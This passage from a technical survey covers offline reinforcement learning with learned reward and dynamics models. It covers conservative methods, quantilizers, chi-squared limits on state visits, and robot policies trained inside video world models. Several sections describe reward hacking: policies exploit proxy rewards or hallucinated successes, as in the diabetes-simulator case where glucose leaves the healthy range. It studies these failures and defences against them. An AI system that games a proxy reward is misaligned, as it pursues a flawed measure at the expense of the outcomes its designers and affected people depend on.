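COMBO also has a guarantee against doing much worse than the behaviour policy. The short form of this guarantee includes sampling error and dynamics error but not reward error, because it omits every term that grows more slowly than the square of the horizon. The reward error grows only linearly with the horizon. Omitting it is reasonable for long tasks with accurate rewards, but it could be the largest term if the reward model is poor.

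In experiments, COMBO did best on tasks that differed from those in the data. On a task from the MOPO paper, making a running robot jump, COMBO earned a return of 5,309, compared with 4,017 for MOPO, 3,229 for MOReL and 741 for CQL. In another task, the data came from a robot arm that had learned to open a door, but the rewards were changed to favour closing it. COMBO succeeded 98% of the time, and MOPO, the next best method, succeeded 66% of the time.

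Yu and colleagues blame poor uncertainty estimates for the other methods' results. When they fitted a straight line relating MOPO's uncertainty measure to the true model error on two of these tasks, the measure predicted the error badly. Lu and colleagues had found fairly good rank correlations for the same measure on other datasets. Both findings can be true because a measure can rank errors roughly correctly while being wrong about their size. COMBO's advantage over penalties did not hold on the 12 standard D4RL datasets, where it averaged 66.8 in a comparison that Ni and colleagues later compiled, against 70.3 for MOPO and 61.6 for CQL.

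### What a merged error hides

If a Bellman target is 2 too high, Q learns a value that is 2 too high, whether the reward was inflated or the transition happened to reach an unusually good state. Kumar and colleagues' theory accordingly uses a single constant for the random variation in rewards and transitions. Combining the two errors is convenient because both are already in units of return and the agent needs one weight instead of two.

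But the merged formula divides both errors by the same √n, which is correct only if every recorded transition comes with its own measured reward. When people supply preference labels instead, the designer fits a reward model to the labels and uses it to fill in the rewards. If the model overestimates the reward for a transition that appears a thousand times, the data repeat the same error a thousand times, and collecting more transitions does not reduce it.

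The penalty does not help much either. If an action makes up half the records in some state and the policy always takes it, CQL subtracts α, no matter how few labels support the action's reward. The designer also cannot tell from a merged error whether to collect more transitions or more labels.

### Staying close to a trusted policy

Another conservative approach limits how much more often the agent may take any action than a trusted base policy would. *New paper* (2015), a summary from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes such an agent, Jessica Taylor's quantilizer. It ranks the available options by predicted value and picks at random from the top fraction q, with options weighted by how often the base policy would choose them. At q = 1 it imitates the base policy, and as q approaches zero it becomes an ordinary maximizer.

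Let each option x be a complete plan for acting, chosen once at the start. Let b(x) be the probability that the base policy chooses it and π(x) the probability that the quantilizer does. Because the quantilizer picks only from a fraction q of the base policy's choices, π(x) is at most b(x)/q. For any cost c(x) that is never negative,

Σ π(x)c(x) ≤ Σ [b(x)/q]c(x) = (1/q) × Σ b(x)c(x).

The quantilizer's expected cost is at most 1/q times that of the base policy. A plan has the same effects in the real environment whether the quantilizer or the base policy chose it, so the bound also holds for costs that depend on the true trajectory. The derivation uses neither learned model. The models determine which plans rank highest, so errors in them can make the quantilizer choose badly, but they cannot push its expected cost above the bound.

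The running example shows that the bound can be exact. Suppose the trusted policy chooses the safe plan 95% of the time and the risky plan 5% of the time. A plan's loss is how far its true value falls below the safe plan's 0.45. The risky plan's loss is 0.20, so the trusted policy's expected loss is 0.01. The models wrongly rank the risky plan first, so a quantilizer with q = 0.1 chooses it half the time, for an expected loss of 0.10. This is ten times the trusted policy's expected loss, but half that of an agent that always takes the top-ranked plan. With q = 0.05, the quantilizer would also always choose the risky plan.

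Quantilizing also weakens the optimizer's curse. In the earlier case of 1,000 equally good plans, independent errors in the two models caused the top plan to be overestimated by 0.46 on average. An agent that picks at random from the top 10% overestimates its plan by about 0.25 on average, and searching through more plans barely changes this figure.

No other policy that obeys the same limit on probabilities has a higher predicted value. However, the protection depends on how good the base policy is. MIRI points out that quantilizers do badly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low value. If a surgeon's usual decisions prevent many deaths and cause a few, a quantilizer might cause up to 1/q times as many deaths without preventing more, because the bound limits expected harm but not the loss of benefits.

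Repeated decisions are also a problem. An agent that quantilizes each of 20 steps separately with q = 0.5 can make some trajectories over a million times as likely as the base policy would. To keep every 20-step trajectory at most ten times as likely as under the base policy, an agent that spreads the allowance evenly could make each action at most 12% more likely.

*Two-Step Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Actions* (Xu, Suresh and colleagues, 2024) limits the agent's actions at each step. The agent fits a reward model to preference labels, then considers only actions whose probability under an imitation of the behaviour policy is at least p. When the set of actions is finite, this prevents any action from becoming more than 1/p times as likely as it is under the imitation. For continuous robot movements, the agent instead stays within a fixed distance of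 the imitated action.

They contrast this hard limit with the KL penalty common in language-model training, which penalizes the agent by the average log ratio of its own probabilities to the base policy's. A sufficiently inflated reward can outweigh a KL penalty, but it cannot make an excluded action available again. The method found better policies than the ones that produced the data, but the agent trained with the true transition rule, so the reward model was the only source of model error.

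### Limits on actions and limits on visited states

Small changes in a policy's actions can greatly change which states it visits. Suppose a base policy has a 0.1% chance at each step of taking an action that does irreversible damage, and a new policy has a 1% chance. In any one state, the two policies behave almost the same. After 100 steps, the base policy has done the damage in about 10% of runs and the new policy in 63%.

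*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) describes a realistic case in a simulator of patients with diabetes. The true reward measured the patient's health, but the proxy reward used in training prioritized saving money on insulin. One policy gave only slightly less insulin than the base policy at each step, yet blood glucose ended up far outside the healthy range. The paper proves that almost no limit on action probabilities alone can guarantee an improvement in true reward.

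A limit on visits can give such a guarantee. The paper assumes the proxy has a correlation of r with the true reward across the states and actions the base policy visits. It defines reward hacking as optimizing such a proxy and getting less true reward than the base policy does.

To derive the guarantee, measure both rewards in standard deviations from their averages under the base policy. The proxy then equals r times the true reward plus a remainder that is uncorrelated with the true reward and has a standard deviation of √(1 − r²). Let χ² be the chi-squared divergence between the new policy's visits and the base policy's. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the change in visits can raise the average remainder by at most √(1 − r²) × √χ². Subtracting this from the proxy gain leaves

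true gain ≥ [proxy gain − √((1 − r²)χ²)] / r.

For example, if r is 0.8, then √(1 − r²) is 0.6. If the new policy gains one standard deviation of proxy reward by spending all its time in half of what the base policy visits, χ² is 1 and the true reward rises by at least (1 − 0.6)/0.8 = 0.5 standard deviations. If it makes the same gain in only a fifth of what the base policy visits, χ² is 4 and the formula allows a loss of up to 0.25 standard deviations. The bound does not apply if the new policy visits anything that the base policy never does.

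Laidlaw and colleagues turn this into a training method that subtracts a multiple of √χ² from the proxy reward. They estimate χ² with a second network that learns to tell the two policies' visits apart. The table shows the median true reward over five training runs:

| Task | Base policy | Proxy, no limit | Limit on actions | Limit on visits | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.4 | −1.29 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
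| Pandemic response | −12.3 | −29.6 | −12.3 | −11.2 | −2.65 |
| Glucose control (thousands) | −72.6 | −599 | −74.8 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.24 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Both limits prevented the severe failures caused by optimizing the proxy without restriction. In glucose control, limiting visits closed 86% of the gap between the base policy and training on the true reward, while limiting actions did not improve on the base policy. In watering tomatoes, the agent with limited visits outscored the one trained on the true reward. In the pandemic task, limiting visits closed only 11% of the gap. The researchers chose the best penalty weight for each method using the true reward, which a designer with only a proxy cannot do. A version that counted visited states but ignored actions scored −2.18 on traffic control, worse than either limit on actions in that task.

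For single-turn language models, limits on actions and on visits are the same, so the experiment compared chi-squared with KL penalties. Chi-squared averages the ratio of a response's probability under the trained model to its probability under the base model, while KL averages the logarithm of that ratio. For a response that has become a thousand times as likely, the ratio is 1,000 and its logarithm is about 7. The base model scored 16.37, compared with 16.81 with the KL penalty and 16.94 with the chi-squared penalty. The difference between the penalties was modest, about half the standard deviation across KL runs (0.27).

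*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) keeps the correlation assumption but replaces the fixed penalty with robust optimization, which moves the approach back towards worst-case planning.

All of Laidlaw and colleagues' agents trained in the true simulators, so they could observe their actual visits. An offline agent has to predict its visits with a learned dynamics model, and if that model is wrong, the agent may break the limit without detecting it. A limit on whole trajectories avoids this problem. The probability of a trajectory is the product of its action probabilities and its transition probabilities. The transition probabilities are the same for both policies, so they cancel in the ratio, and the agent can check the limit from action probabilities alone. However, when trajectories are long, this limit allows only a very small change per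 step.

CQL and COMBO fit the same pattern. CQL's average penalty in a state is a chi-squared divergence between the action probabilities of the learned policy and those of the policy that collected the data. When f = 1, COMBO's average penalty is a chi-squared divergence between the distribution of state-action pairs in model rollouts and their distribution in the data, so it also depends on the dynamics model.

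### Averaging over models instead of assuming the worst

In December 2025, Ni and colleagues challenged the view that an offline agent has to be conservative at all. Their NEUBAY agent maximizes its average value over the plausible models:

max over π of the average of V(π; m), with m drawn from the models that fit the data.

Each model m predicts both rewards and transitions. For any policy, the average value across these models is at least as high as the value under the worst m.

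Averaging achieves little unless the agent can also learn after deployment. Suppose a known option pays 0.5 per try, and an unrecorded option pays either 0.2 or 0.8 with equal probability. Both are worth 0.5 per try on average, so an agent that must commit to one has no reason to prefer either. But an agent with 100 tries can test the unrecorded option ten times, which is almost always enough to tell what it pays, and then use the better option for the rest. It earns about 80 in the good case and 47 in the bad case, compared with 50 for an agent that never experiments.

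NEUBAY gives its policy a memory of past states, actions and rewards. It trains 100 networks to represent the plausible models and generates each whole imagined trajectory with a single network, so the policy can learn to infer which environment it is in. Layer normalization, which rescales the signals inside each network, limits how far predictions can drift over these long trajectories. Without it, the predicted states in one test diverged after about ten steps.

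Ni and colleagues tested NEUBAY on 33 datasets of simulated robots. It set the highest average score on seven, and three of these gains were statistically significant. Over whole benchmarks, the best conservative method still did better:

| Benchmark | NEUBAY | Best conservative method in the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| D4RL locomotion (12 datasets) | 80.1 | 83.6 |
| NeoRL locomotion (9 datasets) | 64.7 | 73.3 |
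| Adroit hand control (6 datasets) | 21.1 | 28.1 |
| AntMaze navigation (6 datasets) | 28.8 | 64.9 |

For Adroit and AntMaze, the last column includes only methods that learn a dynamics model.

NEUBAY's results depended heavily on the data. It was among the best methods on 5 of 11 datasets from poor policies, 5 of 7 from mediocre policies with moderately broad coverage, and 3 of 15 from mediocre policies with narrow coverage. This fits the argument from the two options. There is more to gain from trying something else when the recorded behaviour is poor, but the models need enough variety in the data to predict what will happen. In AntMaze, rewards are also rare and contact between the robot and its surroundings is hard to predict.

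Ablations of NEUBAY raise doubts about how much of its performance comes from adaptation. Cutting the ensemble from 100 networks to five lowered the D4RL locomotion average from 80.1 to 65.9. Removing the policy's memory lowered that average only to 75.8 and raised the NeoRL score from 64.7 to 66.8. A policy without memory cannot learn which environment it is in, so the long imagined trajectories and large ensemble probably account for most of the success on these tasks. Memory was essential in AntMaze, where removing it cut the average on the four tasks with any success from 43.2 to 1.3.

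The approach is also limited when the reward comes from preference labels. NEUBAY can correct its beliefs about rewards after deployment only because it receives numerical rewards then. A hospital's agent would see how patients respond, and so could learn about the dynamics, but it would receive no reward unless clinicians kept judging its decisions. For fixed dynamics, averaging over reward models without new feedback is the same as optimizing their mean, which gives no protection against plans whose reward the mean overestimates.

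Averaging can also hide rare disasters. If 99 models predict a gain of 1 and one predicts a loss of 50, the average is a gain of 0.49, so the agent goes ahead. Ni and colleagues recommend their method for settings that allow adaptation after deployment, and suggest restoring uncertainty penalties where safety is critical.

The pessimistic methods differ in what they have to know. The table separates conservative objectives that change the value estimate, such as CQL and COMBO, from those that restrict the policy:

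| Method | What it must estimate | What it guarantees | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty penalty | An upper bound on each model's error at every imagined step | Estimated value never exceeds true value, if the bounds hold | Models agree on a wrong prediction, or the penalty weights are wrong |
| Worst-case set | All reward and dynamics models that fit the data, and the worst pair for each policy | Small loss against any well-covered policy, if the sets contain the truth | The model families exclude the truth, or the search misses the worst pair |
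| Conservative value estimate | How common the policy's behaviour is in the data | Estimated value does not exceed true value on average, if the weight is large enough | The required weight depends on unknown errors, and common actions with wrong rewards keep their high values |
| Limit relative to a trusted policy | The trusted policy's action probabilities, and also its visits if the limit applies to them | For a limit of 1/q on whole trajectories, expected cost at most 1/q times the trusted policy's | The trusted policy is itself harmful, or the limit is too loose to protect or too tight to allow improvement |

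## What happens when caution covers only one model

Caution about the dynamics can make up for some errors in the reward model. In the two-plan example, suppose the agent assumes the worst plausible dynamics but trusts the reward model's scores. It then values the risky plan at 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 and the safe plan at 0.85 × 0.5 = 0.425, so it still chooses correctly. But if the reward model scored the risky plan's goal at 0.9 instead of 0.8, the agent would value that plan at 0.45 and choose it. The protection also shrinks as the dynamics model improves. When there are thousands of recorded attempts at a plan, caution about its dynamics subtracts almost nothing from its estimated value, so it offsets almost none of any overestimate of the plan's reward.

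### Overrated steps in familiar data

Offline agents often improve on their data by stitching, or joining the start of one recorded trajectory to the end of another that passes through the same state. *In-Dataset Trajectory Return Regularization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Tu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) shows how a biased reward model can mislead this process. Its example has six states and four recorded trajectories: 1→3→5, 1→4→6, 2→4→5 and 2→4→6. The reward model gives the step from 4 to 5 a reward of 3, but the true reward is 2. An agent in state 1 can join 1→4 to 4→5, although no recorded trajectory follows that route.

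Suppose that 1→3→5 is worth 2.5 in total, 2→4 is worth 1, and 1→4 and 4→6 are worth nothing. The stitched route is truly worth 2, but the agent estimates it at 3 and prefers it to the better route through state 3. Both of its steps are in the data, so a penalty on unfamiliar dynamics or unrecorded actions would not prevent the mistake. The preference labels don't reveal it either, because the same trajectories win the example's four labelled comparisons whether the step from 4 to 5 is worth 2 or 3. Fitting the reward model by maximum likelihood would even favour the higher score, since the trajectory with that step won both of its comparisons.

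Stitching also makes the optimizer's curse worse. Suppose four equally good trajectories each have ten segments and meet after every segment, and the reward model's error on each segment is independent with a standard deviation of 0.1. An agent that picks the highest-scoring whole trajectory overestimates its reward by about 0.33 on average. An agent that picks the highest-scoring option for each segment overestimates the total reward by about 1.03, because it no longer has to accept a trajectory's underrated segments along with its overrated ones.

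Tu and colleagues' method, DTR, limits stitching early in training. Its policy is a Decision Transformer, a network that learns to imitate recorded actions given the return that followed them. When given a high target return in state 1, the network draws only on recorded trajectories that include state 1, so it heads for state 3. DTR adds a term to the training objective to favour actions with high estimated value, and steadily increases the term's weight from zero. DTR also rescales each reward model's predictions before averaging them, which makes differences between states clearer and amplifies errors less than rescaling the average would.

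On nine D4RL datasets with preference labels from crowdworkers, DTR averaged 82.9. A Decision Transformer alone averaged 67.5, and IQL, a standard offline algorithm, averaged 73.3 with learned rewards. An existing hybrid of the two approaches averaged 78.3, so some stitching seems worth keeping. Holding the weight on estimated value constant lowered DTR's average to 79.6, but that difference is not much larger than the variation between seeds. Tu and colleagues did not measure how often their agents followed overrated stitched routes, so the scores support their explanation only indirectly.

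Another remedy is to lower the predicted rewards before offline learning begins. *The Provable Benefits of Unsupervised Data Sharing for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2023) considers an agent with a small dataset that includes numerical rewards and a larger one that does not. Its method, Provable Data Sharing (PDS), fits ten reward models to the labelled data. For each unlabelled step, PDS takes the lowest of the ten predictions and subtracts a multiple of their spread. If the result is negative, it uses zero, the lowest possible reward. A pessimistic offline algorithm then trains on all the data.

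Hu and colleagues prove a bound for an idealized version in which rewards and transition probabilities are linear in d known features. With rewards between 0 and 1, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the loss is at most

[1/(1 − γ)²] √(d³/(N₀C₀ + N₁C₁)) + [1/(1 − γ)] √(d²/(N₀C₀)).

N₀ and N₁ are the numbers of labelled and unlabelled steps. C₀ and C₁ measure how well each dataset covers the best policy. Higher values mean better coverage, unlike with the concentrability coefficient. The first term is the error of offline learning, including uncertainty about the dynamics, and the second is the reward error. Adding 15 times as much unlabelled data with the same coverage cuts the first term to a quarter but leaves the second unchanged. Plain reward prediction has no such guarantee, because an overestimated reward can undo the pessimism of the later stage. Tu and colleagues prove a similar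 two-part bound for an agent that plans against the worst plausible reward model, but not for DTR itself.

### Good behaviour from wrong rewards

Caution about unfamiliar behaviour can sometimes protect an agent from a reward function that is completely wrong. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* trained agents with zero rewards, with random rewards between 0 and 1, and with the true rewards negated. The table shows results for a simulated one-legged robot that should hop forward without falling. The "medium" data come from one partly trained policy, and the "medium-replay" data from many policies at different stages of training. ATAC is an algorithm with proven pessimism guarantees, and CQL is the conservative method described earlier.

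| Data and algorithm | Imitation | True rewards | Zero | Random | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium, ATAC | 53.3 | 84.8 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
| Medium, CQL | 53.3 | 85.0 | 55.0 | 36.9 | 89.0 |
| Medium-replay, ATAC | 26.7 | 101.5 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
| Medium-replay, CQL | 26.7 | 79.7 | 1.9 | 7.6 | 5.8 |

On the medium data, ATAC did better with any of the wrong rewards than with the true ones. The paper attributes this to pessimism, which gives the agent an incentive to stay within the data. Suppose rewards can range from −1 to 1, γ is 0.99, and the agent gives anything outside the data the lowest possible value, −100. With zero rewards, staying within the data forever is worth 0, so the agent stays. Even if a reversed reward gives it −0.5 per step, staying is worth −50, which is still better than leaving. In the medium data, staying means continuing to hop, because the recordings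 stop when the robot falls. The average recording lasted 457 steps, but ATAC agents trained on zero rewards stayed up for almost all of the 1,000 steps allowed.

The paper proves that such an agent will do nearly as well as the best policy if three conditions hold. The data must cover the best policy, and the algorithm must be pessimistic enough. The data must also have a "positive bias", meaning that any policy that stays within the data and does well on the wrong reward is also close to the best on the true reward. Data from an optimal policy have this bias, since the only way to stay within them is to follow that policy. Data in which longer trajectories are better can also have it. The proof covers MOPO and MOReL, but the experiments tested only algorithms without a learned dynamics model.

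When the data lack this bias, the reward matters again. The medium-replay data contain many ways to stay upright, so the agent needs a reward to choose between them. HalfCheetah, a two-legged running robot, cannot end a recording early by falling. On its medium data, CQL scored 57.2 with true rewards but 43 to 44 with wrong ones, about the same as imitation. In a door-opening task, CQL succeeded 82% of the time with true rewards and at most 12% with wrong ones. More varied data can therefore make an agent more vulnerable to a poor reward model, even though they allow better policies when the reward is accurate.

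Two details of the experiments make the results less striking. The datasets with wrong rewards omitted the steps in which the robot fell, so that falling counted as leaving the data. On hopping data from a random policy, ATAC scored 22.6 with zero rewards and 5.6 with the original data and rewards. With true rewards and the falls removed, it scored 18.8, so most of the difference came from removing the falls. As in the benchmark studies described earlier, the researchers tuned the degree of pessimism in the true environment, separately for each dataset and reward.

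### Zero as a reward label

Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *How to Leverage Unlabeled Data in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, give every unlabelled step the lowest possible reward, zero, instead of predicting its reward. A zero label can underrate a step but never overrate it, so optimization has no inflated predictions to exploit. If a random 10% of the steps have labels, setting the rest to zero cuts the average reward of every kind of step to a tenth of its true value, which leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. The ranking can change when the labelled and unlabelled data differ.

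The table shows their scores on the hopping robot with 10,000 labelled steps and a million unlabelled ones:

| Labelled data | Unlabelled data | Labelled data only | Zero labels | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | Random | 77.1 | 78.8 | 86.1 |
| Expert | Medium | 77.1 | 64.8 | 64.6 |
| Medium | Random | 28.7 | 9.9 | 38.9 |
| Medium | Expert | 28.7 | 106.7 | 107.5 |
| Random | Expert | 9.6 | 95.9 | 102.8 |

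Labelling the unlabelled data with zero reward worked nearly as well as using the true rewards when that data came from an expert policy. It seriously hurt performance when the labelled data came from a medium-quality policy and the unlabelled data from a random one. In that case, keeping only the unlabelled steps with high conservative value estimates raised the score from 9.9 to 33.2. When the labelled data came from an expert and the unlabelled data from a medium-quality policy, even the true rewards lowered the score, so the zero rewards were probably not the cause of the drop.

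Hu and colleagues got almost the opposite result for random labelled data and expert unlabelled data. On the same robot, zero labels scored 4.3, plain reward predictions 84.7 and PDS 92.3. They used IQL instead of Yu and colleagues' CQL, and had only twice as much unlabelled data as labelled data instead of a hundred times as much. The results likely differ because random steps made up a third of Hu and colleagues' data and, with zero labels, were the only steps with positive rewards, so the agent had reason to copy them. In Yu and colleagues' experiment, random steps were only about 1% of the data, and CQL discourages rare actions.

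In Hu and colleagues' test with expert labelled data and random unlabelled data, zero labels scored 53.3, compared with 42.7 for PDS and 27.9 for plain predictions. PDS lies between the other two approaches, because a penalty weight of zero gives plain predictions and a very large one gives zero labels. PDS had the highest score of the three in 8 of 10 tests on walking and hopping robots. But it also beat agents trained with true reward labels, in one case by 101.4 to 15.8. True labels contain no overestimates, so preventing overestimation cannot be the only reason PDS succeeds.

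### Which behaviour the reward error favours

A single overrated step misleads the agent in Tu and colleagues' example, but reversing every reward does not harm ATAC's performance on the medium hopping data. The effect of a reward error depends on which behaviour it favours, which explains both results. If the error favours behaviour outside the data, the agent chooses that behaviour only when the error exceeds the penalty for leaving the data plus the true difference in value. If the error favours one recorded behaviour over another, there is little or no penalty, and the harm depends on how much worse the favoured behaviour is.

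Suppose the best recorded plan is worth 0.45 and the reward error inflates the value of another plan by 0.3. If the other plan is unrecorded and the agent subtracts at least 0.3 for unfamiliarity, the error does no harm. If it is recorded, the agent may choose it. The agent then loses at most 0.05 if every recorded plan is worth at least 0.40, but it can lose almost 0.3 if the recorded plans range from 0 to 0.45. The agent therefore needs to be cautious about the reward as well as the dynamics, unless the reward error mainly favours unfamiliar behaviour or all the recorded behaviour is good.

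Good data can also make a method seem better at handling reward errors than it is. Nearly half of DTR's total gain over IQL across the nine D4RL datasets came from the medium hopping data, where DTR scored 90.7 and IQL scored 50.8. ATAC scored 94.0 on that dataset with no reward information. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* suggests testing algorithms with wrong rewards as well as true ones, to separate the effect of the reward from that of the data. The paper also warns that if the data favour behaviour the designer doesn't want, even a correct reward may not produce the intended policy.

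### Corrupted rewards and corrupted transitions

Another kind of experiment corrupts only the rewards or only the transitions. In *Towards Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning under Diverse Data Corruption*, Yang, Zhong and colleagues (2023) corrupted 30% of the steps in the medium-replay data for three simulated robots. In one version, they added random noise to the rewards or to the recorded next states. In the other, they reversed the sign of the rewards or changed the next states in ways chosen to mislead a value function. The table shows scores averaged over the three robots. EDAC is a pessimistic method that uses an ensemble of value functions, and RIQL is the paper's modified version of IQL.

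| Algorithm | Noisy rewards | Noisy next states | Reversed rewards | Adversarial next states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CQL | 57.6 | 9.9 | 38.3 | 1.0 |
| EDAC | 15.2 | 0.7 | 39.6 | 1.2 |
| IQL | 59.1 | 18.6 | 57.8 | 9.3 |
| RIQL | 70.5 | 57.6 | 65.0 | 54.0 |

Corrupted transitions did more damage to every algorithm. Plain imitation, which uses neither rewards nor next states, averaged 23.8, so the first three algorithms would have done better to ignore the corrupted next states.

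If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ is 0.99, a wrong reward can change a Bellman target by at most 1, while a wrong next state can change it by up to 99. The two penalty weights differ by the same factor. Yang and colleagues found that corrupted transitions produced far more extreme targets than corrupted rewards did. RIQL reduces the influence of these extremes by using the Huber loss, which grows linearly rather than quadratically for large errors.

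IQL normally takes the lower of two value estimates. This pessimism helped when rewards were corrupted, but when transitions were corrupted it pushed the estimates steadily lower until they became hugely negative, and a single estimate worked better. RIQL instead takes a chosen quantile of a larger ensemble, so the designer can make it less pessimistic.

These experiments do not show that ordinary errors in a dynamics model matter more than ordinary errors in a reward model, because corrupting the same share of steps does not necessarily do comparable damage. A given amount of noise in a robot's position can affect return very differently from the same amount in its reward. *Uncertainty-based Offline Variational Bayesian Reinforcement Learning for Robustness under Diverse Data Corruptions* (2024) used a harsher reward corruption because earlier work had found that small changes in reward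 often hardly affect offline algorithms.

Random corruption of rewards is also unusually easy to average out. Reversing the sign of 30% of the rewards at random multiplies the average reward by 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, which leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. The errors of a reward model fitted to too few labels do not average out in this way. On the medium-replay hopping data, CQL scored 70.8 when Yang and colleagues added noise to 30% of the rewards. It scored only 7.6 in the survival-instinct experiments, where random numbers replaced all the rewards. CQL therefore probably tolerated the noise because the other rewards were still informative.

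The algorithms in the table also learn values directly from recorded transitions. A fitted dynamics model could average out some of the noise in the next states, but it would add systematic errors. A direct test would keep the errors in both learned models fixed and remove pessimism about one model at a time. The MCP ablation does not do this, because setting one of its weights to zero makes the pessimism about that model unlimited instead of removing it.

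## Policies trained inside learned simulators

Some robot policies now train almost entirely inside generated video, where errors in both the dynamics and the reward can affect what they learn. The policy is usually a vision-language-action model, which maps camera images and a written instruction to the robot's next movements. A video model serves as the dynamics model. It generates the frames that should follow those movements, and the policy uses these frames to choose its next movements. A reward model, usually a small classifier or a general vision-language model, then checks the frames for success.

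### How a failed attempt earns a reward

As in the earlier grasping example, the video model may show the gripper lifting a cup that it would miss in reality. The reward model then scores the grasp as a success because that is what the frames show. The reward model can also misclassify an accurate video, or fail on blurred frames unlike any in its training footage.

On simulator footage, the classifier in *GroundedDream* accepted about 11% of failures and 97% of successes. Suppose it is equally accurate on generated frames, and the video model turns 20% of failed attempts into apparent successes. The share of failed attempts that earn a reward is then

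0.20 × 0.97 + 0.80 × 0.11 ≈ 0.28.

A perfect classifier would lower the false-reward rate to 0.20, and a perfect video model would lower it to 0.11. False rewards do the most damage when the policy is weak. If the policy succeeds 14% of the time and every success is rewarded, about 63% of the rewarded attempts are failures. At a true success rate of 90%, only 3% are failures.

Many of these systems update the policy with group relative policy optimization (GRPO). It runs several attempts from the same starting point and gives each an advantage equal to its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. GRPO needs no learned value function, so the edge-of-reach problem does not arise, but it is sensitive to rare false successes. A group of eight failed attempts should not change the policy, because their rewards are all equal. If each failure has an independent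 5% chance of a false reward, about a third of such groups contain at least one, and the update then makes a failed movement more likely.

### Restarts and retraining

*WoVR* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) calls a mismatch between imagined and real outcomes a hallucination. Besides using a more stable video model, the system limits hallucinations in two main ways.

It starts some imagined trajectories from recorded frames just before the point where the policy tends to fail, which avoids the errors that could come from generating the earlier video. If each generated chunk of video had a 2% chance of a serious error, a third of trajectories would be wrong after 20 chunks.

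Jiang and colleagues train the video model on 1,500 trajectories from the initial policy, then improve the policy inside that model. They then collect another 1,000 trajectories with the improved policy and train the video model on those too.

They tested WoVR on LIBERO, a simulated benchmark with four suites of ten robot-arm tasks each. The benchmark's own simulator plays the part of the real world. The initial policy had imitated one demonstration per task, and every training method could use 2,500 trajectories per suite from the simulator. The table shows success rates in percent:

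| Method | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial policy | 63.6 | 36.4 | 48.2 | 13.8 | 40.5 |
| GRPO in the simulator | 66.6 | 45.2 | 52.2 | 14.6 | 44.6 |
| WMPO | 67.8 | 65.4 | 56.6 | 13.8 | 50.9 |
| WoVR | 84.2 | 80.8 | 77.4 | 35.8 | 69.5 |

WMPO gained nothing on the long tasks, where the initial policy rarely succeeded and imagined trajectories had the most time to go wrong.

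In ablations on the Spatial and Object suites, the full WoVR system averaged 82.5%, compared with 79.7% without restarts and 77.5% when all 2,500 trajectories came from the initial policy. WMPO averaged 66.6% on the same suites, so about two thirds of WoVR's lead remained without retraining. Much of that lead probably comes from the video model, which keeps the first frame of the trajectory as a fixed reference to stop the scene from drifting.

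The training curves are a better reason to retrain. Before retraining, success in the imagined environment could keep rising while success in the simulator lagged behind, as one would expect if the policy were exploiting the video model. After retraining, the two curves were closer together.

Changing the reward model made less difference. Jiang and colleagues compared their small image classifier with a larger vision-language model that scored progress from 0 to 10. The larger model sped up early learning, but final success was similar, and imagined trajectories took about three times as long to produce. Both reward models judged the output of the same video model, so both could reward the same convincing false success, and their similar results don't show that reward errors are harmless.

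*WoVR+* (Zhou, Jiang et al., 2026) extends the restarts to tasks with several stages. Each stage has its own recorded starting states, reward and short horizon, so practice on the third stage does not depend on the video model predicting the first two correctly. The method also keeps exploratory movements smooth, because jittery ones can make the video model's predictions worse. On a four-stage phone-packaging task, a real robot's success rate rose from 30% to 75%. If the stages were equally hard and independent, the success rate per stage would have risen from 74% to 93%. Because the stages are trained separately, the policy may finish one in a position that the next stage's starting states do not include.

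*Rollback* compares actions by returning to an intermediate point in a trajectory and trying different movements from there. It labels each movement by how often its continuations succeed relative to the best alternative. An error that multiplies every movement's success rate by the same factor therefore cancels out, but one that favours a particular movement still distorts the labels.

Retraining the video model mattered most in Rollback's ball-tossing task. The initial policy landed 23 of 90 throws. It landed 24 after training with a frozen video model and 36 after training with a regularly updated one. In a task of pulling blocks from a tower, the difference was small enough to be due to chance (97 successes in 150 trials with the frozen model and 104 with the updated one).

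Both systems collect new data, so they can be less cautious. This works well for a robot that can safely fail many times. An agent that has only hospital records can restart imagined trajectories from recorded states, but it cannot run its improved policy to find out where the dynamics model is wrong.

### Discounting rewards from doubtful video

A cheaper option is to keep the video model fixed and trust it less. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *HaWMPO*, train a network to give each eight-frame chunk of video a hallucination score H between 0 and 1. The reward R then becomes

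R̂ = (1 − αH)R,

where α sets the strength of the discount. With α = 0.3, a success with a hallucination score of 0.5 earns 0.85 instead of 1.

To train the scorer, Chen and colleagues generated video from recorded actions and measured how far it departed from the recorded frames. The score therefore estimates prediction error directly rather than from disagreement between models, so in principle it can flag a false grasp that every member of an ensemble would predict. People labelled 50 chunks, 18 of them as hallucinated, and the scorer rated a hallucinated chunk as worse than a faithful one 94% of the time. A standard measure of image quality did so only 31% of the time, so the hallucinated chunks tended to look better than the faithful ones. Image quality nonetheless makes up a quarter of the scorer's training target.

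The discount addresses only some of the loop's errors. If the video is faithful but the reward model mistakes a failure for a success, H should be low, so the false success keeps almost its full reward. The discount also doesn't correct false failures. When a movement would work but the video shows it failing, R is 0, so R̂ is 0 for any H. Leaving doubtful chunks out of the update would treat false successes and false failures alike.

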